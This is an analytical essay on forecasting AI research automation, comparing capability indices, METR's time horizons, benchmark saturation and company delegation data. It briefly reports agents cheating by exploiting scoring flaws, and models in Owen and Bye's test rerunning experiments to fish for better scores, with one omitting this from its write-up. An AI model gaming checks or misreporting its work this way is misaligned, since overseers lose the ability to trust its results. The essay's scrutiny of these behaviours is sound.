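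Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found a small advantage for a measure closer to the task. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, and tried to predict the results from the model's capability and measures of how the agents worked together. The R² was 0.373 when they measured capability with a general index and 0.413 when they used a measure based on the tasks themselves, so most of the variation was unexplained either way. Depending on the task and how the agents were organised, a team did from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

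### Converting the index into a time horizon

If an index already contains what a software benchmark shows, it should be possible to calculate one from the other. Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability on their original scale, before Epoch AI stretched it to make the ECI. The formula gives these horizons for three models, next to the ones METR measured on its revised tasks:

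| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours 34 minutes |

Because the formula is exponential, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The horizon doubles with each gain of ln(2) / 3.69, or about 0.19 units. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, enough for 2.9 doublings, or one about every four months. Ho and colleagues' range for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, gives doubling times from 5 months down to 3.4. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is inside that range, so the index and the time horizon show a similar pace.

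The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues could make the same comparison for 18 individual benchmarks, which had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This fits poorly with the view that the most similar-looking test is the best predictor, since SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon both use largely software tasks. The negative R² may be partly due to how few models had both scores.

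Even with an R² of 0.85, the formula can be off by enough to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon is about 60% longer than the formula's estimate, a gap equal to nearly three months of progress at the current pace. METR's change of tasks could explain some of the gap, but it also fits a pattern in which Claude models do better on software than their general scores suggest. The formula is accurate enough for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but much less useful for choosing between two models released a few weeks apart.

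The release-date problem applies here too, because capability and time horizon both rose steeply over the years the data cover. They would have correlated fairly well even if software skill had little to do with other skills. Ho and colleagues did not report how well the formula distinguishes between models released at the same time.

### No test against research automation

These studies predict benchmarks from other benchmarks, and none uses research automation as the outcome. No published study appears to compare an index and a narrow test as predictors of how much research AI has taken over. Pimpale and colleagues came closest by using a general score to forecast results on RE-Bench, but that is also a benchmark. The related work that Chan and colleagues discuss includes theoretical models of automation and more benchmarks, such as MLE-bench, which is based on machine-learning competitions.

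Krakauer notes that the general factor in people strongly predicts outcomes outside the tests, such as job performance and educational attainment. The nearest equivalent in these studies is Maimon and colleagues' comparison of 13 models' test scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, and a plain average of the task scores at 0.86. One task, answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. A single test can therefore predict ratings better than an aggregate when it matches what people reward. But Maimon and colleagues identified that task after comparing all 44 with the ratings, and the highest of 44 correlations will be high partly by luck.

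The release-date problem would be extreme in a similar comparison for research automation. Each company has only a few models that its researchers have used heavily, and almost every measure rose from each model to the next. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose along with general scores, time horizons and the amount of merged code, so any of these would appear to predict it.

To find out which kind of measure better predicts research work, a company would need models that were released at about the same time but rank differently on the two. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are such a pair, since GPT-6 Astra led on the general index and Fable 5.1 led on software. The company could randomly assign one of the two models to each of its research teams and compare how much work the teams completed. One pair would prove little, but results from several pairs would begin to show whether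 the general score or the software score better predicts the amount of work completed.

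## Which kind of measure wears out or is distorted first

A company can use a measure to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 only while such models get different scores on it. Those differences shrink as models become too capable for the measure. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the ability people want to measure.

MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from law to astronomy, wore out as benchmarks usually do. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a perfect model would score about 93%. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

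*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and expert-written benchmarks lasted longer than crowdsourced ones. Keeping the test data private made no difference, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason benchmarks wear out.

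### Too few long tasks

When METR's time horizon wears out, its values become very uncertain. They don't bunch together below a maximum, because the fitted curve can produce a horizon longer than any task in the suite. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, progressing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 13 months. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

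Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires some tasks that it usually solves and some that it usually fails. The suite had about 230 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours and only 19 were longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time, so the upper limit on its horizon depended heavily on the five it never solved.

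METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. It draws whole families of similar tasks first, but a simpler version shows the problem. Suppose METR drew 19 long tasks at random from the original 19, again allowing repeats. On average, five would be tasks Opus 4.6 never solved. About one draw in eleven would contain two or fewer of these tasks, and with so few failures to lower the curve, the estimated horizon would be very long. About one draw in ten would contain eight or more, which would make the horizon much shorter. The lower end of the interval is better constrained because the suite has many shorter tasks that the model mostly solves.

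METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Because there is so little data on long tasks, the horizon also depends on how the model does on very short ones. METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task a probability close to zero, so a few such failures force the curve to slope more gently, and it then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures allowed the curve to drop more steeply.

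METR tried several other curves. One that used the same slope for every model was best at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method. This same-slope curve implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are doubtful too. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. When estimates are this noisy, tasks often rank among the longest because someone overestimated them, so most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is. The published interval doesn't include this error, and ErnestScribbler found that including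 uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%.

Most of METR's alternatives to the standard method lowered the estimated horizons of recent models and had less effect on older ones. So near the top of the suite, the standard method probably exaggerates both the latest model's horizon and recent growth in horizons.

### What harder tasks cost

Longer tasks would relieve most of these problems, but METR would first have to time people doing them. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. At $50 an hour, which Lee gives as METR's minimum, that would cost $160,000, and suitable specialists could cost much more. METR sets a task's length from successful attempts only, so it may pay for a week's work and get no usable measurement. Finding people is also hard. Lee expects that many programmers would have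 to leave their jobs to attempt tasks lasting several weeks.

If METR extended the suite from 30 hours to 160, the best models' horizons would cross the new range in under nine months, assuming they doubled every 3.6 months. A single attempt at one of the longest tasks would cost at least $8,000.

The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 let METR report time horizons of up to 27 hours, whereas it had stopped trusting the earlier suite above 16. At the current pace, though, horizons would reach 54 hours by March 2027 and 108 by the end of June. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Estimates take less work than timed attempts but are less accurate, so the horizons become less certain as METR relies on them more.

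METR also added more open-ended tasks. In one, a model designs an AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score, and they judged none of the results useful. The task is far from saturated, but people have to score every attempt.

Changing the suite also slightly changes what the horizon measures, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged the suite in January.

Cotra raises the more basic problem that human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. A month-long software project is much easier to divide among several people than an hour-long task such as debugging one failing test. If AI could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a group of AIs might handle projects of any size by splitting them up, and a one-year horizon would then mean little more than a two-week one. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough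 might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team of people would need.

### Benchmarks that barely overlap

An aggregate index avoids a fixed ceiling only while people keep making harder benchmarks and testing models on both the old and new ones. Ho and colleagues say the main practical constraint on their method is having enough results, with enough models tested on more than one benchmark.

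When few models link a new benchmark to the rest of the index, a handful of their answers can shift a stronger model's score considerably. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the only linking model has an ECI of 150, and that the benchmark has 100 questions and a slope of 0.2. If the linking model answers one question correctly, the ECI formula gives the benchmark a difficulty of 173. If it answers four correctly, the difficulty is 166. A stronger model then scores 50%, which means that its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this evidence, its ECI is either 173 or 166, a difference of about six months of progress that depends on three of the linking model's answers.

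More linking models would help, particularly if some of them scored well above zero. The example also uses a known slope. In practice, scores near zero provide little information about the slope, so its estimate depends largely on the fitting method's built-in bias toward moderate values.

Ho and colleagues suspect that low scores led them to overestimate the difficulty of their hardest benchmarks. If Epoch AI does the same with a new benchmark, the first model to do well on it will look too capable. The model's ECI should fall as other models get middling scores and the estimate of difficulty improves, so part of a sudden jump at the top of the index could disappear months later.

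If new benchmarks arrive too late, the error goes the other way. The best models score near the maximum on every benchmark, and errors in the answer keys can keep them from scoring higher. On a test like MMLU, a model that knew every answer would still score about 93%. With a slope of 0.2, the formula places that score 13 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A far more capable model would get the same score and so the same place on the scale.

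### Training, leaks and cheating

A company can raise a score more easily when it depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects to using just 14 samples to draw conclusions about AI timelines or the race between the United States and China. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of those that take two to four. The fitted curve passed between these results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. Training the model on the kinds of task in the two-to-four-hour group could have raised that figure considerably, even if the model got no better at other software work.

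A few tasks can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon, as Opus 4.6's results show. About 15% of METR's revised suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench problems. When METR used only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Four RE-Bench problems account for almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. On one of them, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded.

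Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model also did well on other optimisation problems. METR therefore suspects that its success was genuine, not the result of leaked solutions, and that it had such a large effect because there were few long tasks.

Even an honestly obtained result of this kind can mislead a forecaster. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. On the full suite, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every two months. On the private tasks, the rate is closer to one doubling every six months, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stays the same. Two models are too few for a forecast, but a trend fitted to a handful of recent releases has a milder version of the same problem.

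Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. A missed cheat on a long task would raise the time horizon, and the earlier suite had so few long tasks that a handful of missed cases could matter. Epoch AI takes many of its results from other testers and relies on their checks for those results.

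Scores also depend on the prompt, the scaffold and how much compute the model may use. METR adjusts its scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. Ho and colleagues couldn't standardise the results they collected from other evaluators, who generally used different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. A poor scaffold can hide some of a model's capability, while an unusually large compute budget can make the model look better than the product its users will get.

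### What breadth protects against

A problem with a single test has little effect on a broad index. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, 20 undeserved points on one benchmark raise the overall score by only half a point. But if 15 of the 40 test mathematics or coding and a company's training adds 20 points to each, the score rises by 7.5 points, even if the model has improved at nothing else.

AI companies have good reason to concentrate their training on code and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a model to succeed on practice problems, so it requires a way to recognise success. Newsroom America notes that the method has driven gains in both fields but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

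Benchmark builders need answers they can check, which helps explain why mathematics and reasoning are so prominent in the ECI. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes the index less dependent on any one of them, but not much more informative about the rest of research.

The gains in mathematics and coding are real, but they mislead forecasters who treat them as evidence about skills that companies have not trained and nobody has tested. This matters less for forecasts of an Automated Coder, because training a model on software tasks also trains it for the job.

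Many benchmarks also have flaws from the start. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that 27% relied on convenience sampling, the use of whatever material was easy to get. For instance, exams that forbid calculators tend to use easy numbers, so a high score on their questions doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

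Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. Anyone who combines scores from the rest into an index has to make assumptions about how noisy those scores are. A benchmark score with no interval still has a margin of error, which its publisher hasn't calculated, so the width of METR's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, doesn't show that its estimate is less precise.

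### Which way the errors push a forecast

Single benchmarks usually wear out first. METR's suite lasts longer because its tasks range from seconds to many hours, but it becomes unreliable once models solve most of the longest ones. An index can outlast both, although its newest scores are the least secure. Direct measurement has a version of the same problem, since trials of labour uplift become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. The direction of the error depends on the cause:

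| Problem | Measures most affected | Likely effect on a forecast of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the maximum score | Single benchmarks | Too late, because progress seems to stop |
| Few long tasks, with doubtful human times | Time horizon | Could go either way, but probably too early near the top of the suite |
| Little overlap between old and new benchmarks | ECI | Could go either way, but too early if the new benchmarks seem harder than they are |
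| New benchmarks arrive too late | ECI | Too late |
| Companies train for checkable tasks | All benchmark measures | Too early for research as a whole, less so for coding |
| Leaked answers or undetected cheating | Single benchmarks and time horizon | Too early |
| Poor prompts or scaffolds | All benchmark measures | Too late |
| People refuse to work without AI | Trials of labour uplift | Too late |

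## Whether scores on checkable tasks carry over to real research

Even a benchmark with plenty of long tasks, accurate human completion times and no cheating could mislead forecasters of AI research automation. Most benchmarks, including those behind the ECI and METR's time horizon, use tasks that a program can score. Researchers often have to make decisions that have no answer key and get no quick feedback, such as whether a surprising result justifies another month of work.

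AI may also be improving faster on checkable tasks than on others. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities and found it in three measures, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics, the fields that companies have targeted. Progress on WeirdML had not accelerated in the same way. Epoch AI could have missed a change there, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, but it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

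### How benchmark tasks differ from a job

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin bases part of the case against the time horizon on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program marks every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake. The agent's surroundings rarely change unless it changes them. Research at an AI company differs in all these ways. Teams share a limited supply of chips, one bad decision can waste an expensive training run, and colleagues keep changing the code.

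No model in the original 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The usual reply is that models improved at about the same pace on messy tasks as on clean ones, so unrealistic tasks might make the measured time horizon too long without changing how fast it doubles.

Witkin answers that the errors aren't the same size for every task. As Witkin reads METR's research, METR timed too few specialists relative to experienced engineers working outside their speciality. Specialists might save little time on short tasks but a lot on long ones. If they would finish the longest tasks five times as fast as METR's testers, but one-hour tasks no faster, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would shrink to 5.4 hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 8.6 months since February 2025,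 when it was one hour, instead of every 4.4 months.

ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people did the harder tasks, which would create a bias in the opposite direction. Until someone tests both possibilities, the stable doubling time is weaker evidence about research than about METR's tasks.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

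Success varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The low figure is for programming, the skill that benchmarks test most, so a high score on software benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee success at writing every kind of software a company needs.

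OpenAI described its method in September, before updating it for the November figures. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and the task's length was an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even these records of real work omitted some of the work that is hardest to check. If a third of all delegated tasks had uncertain outcomes and the reported success rate was 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

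The November rates also count only successes without intervention. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate was more than double the unaided rate. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" capable of tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The higher total rate helps explain that claim, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

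OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the trend either way. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard tasks of the same length. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the easy share to 72%, the rate doubles to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. But researchers who come to trust their agents may delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the bias. OpenAI could remove more by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

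An agent can be useful even if it often fails. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that researchers can benefit from agents even when they have to fix or discard much of the agents' work.

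### What Google and Anthropic count

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and reported that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's figure of 26% for work led by Claude is a different measure. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

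| Company | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% finished without intervention | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours |
| Anthropic | 26% led by Claude | All AI research and development, weighted by human working time |
| Google DeepMind | About 12% with no person steering or contributing | Code changes |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI counts only tasks that people delegated to an agent, while Anthropic also counts work that nobody delegated. Google's share could stay low even if people's contributions shrank to a single comment on each change. Still, by all three sets of figures, AI does a lot of research work at these companies and people remain closely involved.

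### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam also uses company records to argue that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do at work. For the models in use at each company, the 80% horizon that Naam calculated from ECI scores was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these use the best models available on September 1, whose calculated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figure for both comparisons with OpenAI, the calculated horizon for OpenAI's own models was about 6.6 hours.

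OpenAI's two published success rates for October allow a rough check. The two bands have geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The log-odds of success fall from −0.16 at the first midpoint to −0.62 at the second, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. Fitting METR's curve to these two points gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's 12, but a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.

The 80% horizon is much less certain, because it is far shorter than the two-hour tasks where these data begin. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen by only about eight minutes.

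Much of the gap could also come from whose working time each organisation is estimating. METR's times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a task it puts at 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers between 1 and 3.6 hours. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. The range of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of issues, so this correction is rough.

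One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. METR measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November. Past 80% horizons have been about 5 to 14 times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put the current 80% horizon between 2 and 5.4 hours. Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours therefore looks far too long, and the ratios of 133 and 177 based on it look far too high. The 6.6-hour horizon behind the 33-fold ratio is closer to METR's results. Using METR's range would still leave a gap of 10- to 27-fold.

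The 33-fold ratio would hold even if Anthropic were far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used, because it compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's results. Anthropic's lead is also probably too small to matter much. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous ECI record, held by an OpenAI model, by about four months of progress, while a 33-fold difference in horizon is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace.

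The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR can check that its tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to make a method work that never will. If 20% of requests are impossible, no model can succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's October results would change the horizons as follows:

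| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

The shares are invented, and the true share probably varies by kind of work. For monitoring training runs, it can't be above 21%, since agents succeeded 79% of the time. But if the share were 30%, the gap between the calculated horizon of 6.6 hours and OpenAI's results would be only about fivefold.

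Together, these corrections could remove most of the gap, but corrections that count against the benchmarks should be applied too. Researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to handle, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work. Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't read METR's hours as the length of job that OpenAI can delegate without supervision, but the figure of 33 is too sensitive to definitions to use as a correction factor.

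### Judgement and open-ended research

Performance on delegated tasks is also little evidence of whether AI could decide what to delegate. Kinniment and colleagues tested this kind of judgement more directly in November. Models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people here, but not on coding and optimisation.

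Scoring arguments is relevant to machine learning because researchers regularly have to judge the case for a research plan before any experiment can settle it. The evaluation-design result is harder to interpret. If none of the evaluations the models design is useful, the test can't show whether the models came close, and a fair comparison would need people to design evaluations under the same conditions. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

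Tests like these still play a small part in assessments of new models. METR (2026) used an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of conceptual reasoning to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

A whole research project combines judgement with execution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

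GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its version also made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from repeated runs, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. The final score was easy to compute, but people had to read the transcripts to find out what it meant. The Rundown AI expects that faster AI research will generally require more checking. In October, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

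A lack of original ideas doesn't fully explain the models' failure, because they evidently also struggled to turn a known idea into a working method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO in training, and Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper in a separate experiment, but none of the three matched the original result.

Owen and Bye's test may be harder than it looks because it compares the models with a successful paper, and many human researchers with the same budget would also fail to find a publishable technique. The test has covered only one paper so far, and the two main models it evaluated are no longer the newest.

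Results from political science suggest that judgement is also made up of separate skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It also cites an analysis of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Choosing the next experiment within a project may be easier than choosing the project, which would reconcile these findings.

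OpenAI's researchers reported a similar division, but it changed between models. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

### A fixed gap or a growing one

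If benchmark tasks are easier than real research by a constant factor, forecasters can correct for it. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means AI reaches a given horizon on real work a year later than on the benchmark. If the gap keeps growing, the delay grows too, and a forecaster would need a separate trend for real work.

Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The published success rates from March and October allow a comparison at lower levels of reliability. Fitting METR's curve to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. If this had doubled every 3.6 months and the slope of the curve had stayed the same, agents would have had the following success rates by October:

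| Length of task | March, reported | October, at METR's pace | October, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 53% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 36% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks was almost exactly on pace, and success on the shorter ones was seven points behind. The fitted 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, from 13 to 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's finding that reliability is improving slowly.

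Impossible tasks could produce this pattern without any growth in the gap, because they limit high success rates the most. If 30% of tasks had been impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the rest would have tripled, from 25 to 77 minutes, which is close to the 3.8-fold growth that METR's pace implies. The slow growth Naam found could therefore reflect a real problem with reliability or what researchers ask for.

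These interpretations lead to different forecasts. METR's benchmark horizon would reach one working month in about nine months at the current pace. The 50% horizon on delegated work, starting from OpenAI's 2.2 hours in October, would take about 22 months to reach the same length at that pace, or 31 months if it doubled every five months.

For delegated tasks, the evidence slightly favours a roughly constant gap at success rates near 50%. That evidence is four percentages from one company, seven months apart, and changes in delegation could have affected any of them. At 80% success, the gap may be growing. For choosing research directions, nobody has published a comparable series of results from real work, so forecasters can't yet tell whether a constant correction would be enough. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test, which would start such a series for whole research projects.

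## Whether a faster-rising index shows AI speeding up AI research

The gap between benchmark tasks and real research matters less when people use an index to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research, because they only need to see whether models are improving faster than before. METR tried this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and many forecasters reconsidered their forecast dates after reading the result, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

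### Two lines and a break

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. The additional models make a recent change easier to detect, because any one company releases only a few leading models a year. AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores, which come from a different set of benchmarks, but this doesn't affect the test, which uses only the ratio between two slopes on the same index.

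The test fits two straight lines that meet at a date t₀:

before the break: score = s + b₁(t − t₀)

after the break: score = s + b₂(t − t₀)

Here s is the score at the break, and b₁ and b₂ are the points gained per year before and after it. The acceleration is b₂ / b₁. METR put the break in October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the later slope on METR's chart as 29 points a year. METR's ratio was 1.9, so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year. At these rates, the score rose as much in one year after the break as in 1.9 years before it.

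When there are only a few models after the break, the ratio depends heavily on where the break is placed. Anthropic showed this in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. In the second calculation, the rise to Mythos Preview's high score took place over only two months. By October, METR had more models to work with, including unreleased ones.

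A sharp break is also only one possible description of the data. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises towards infinity. It fitted each curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well the curve predicted the results of models from the next six months. On the three measures that had accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several smoothly bending curves also did well. If progress follows a bending curve, "twice as fast" compares the average rates of two periods, and the ratio will keep changing.

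### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

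METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind that judgement vary a good deal:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
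| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. The choice of method adds more uncertainty, and a value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is closer to the truth. Which explanation is right matters more than most of the statistical details, because under the first, most of the acceleration would be due to an error in the starting point.

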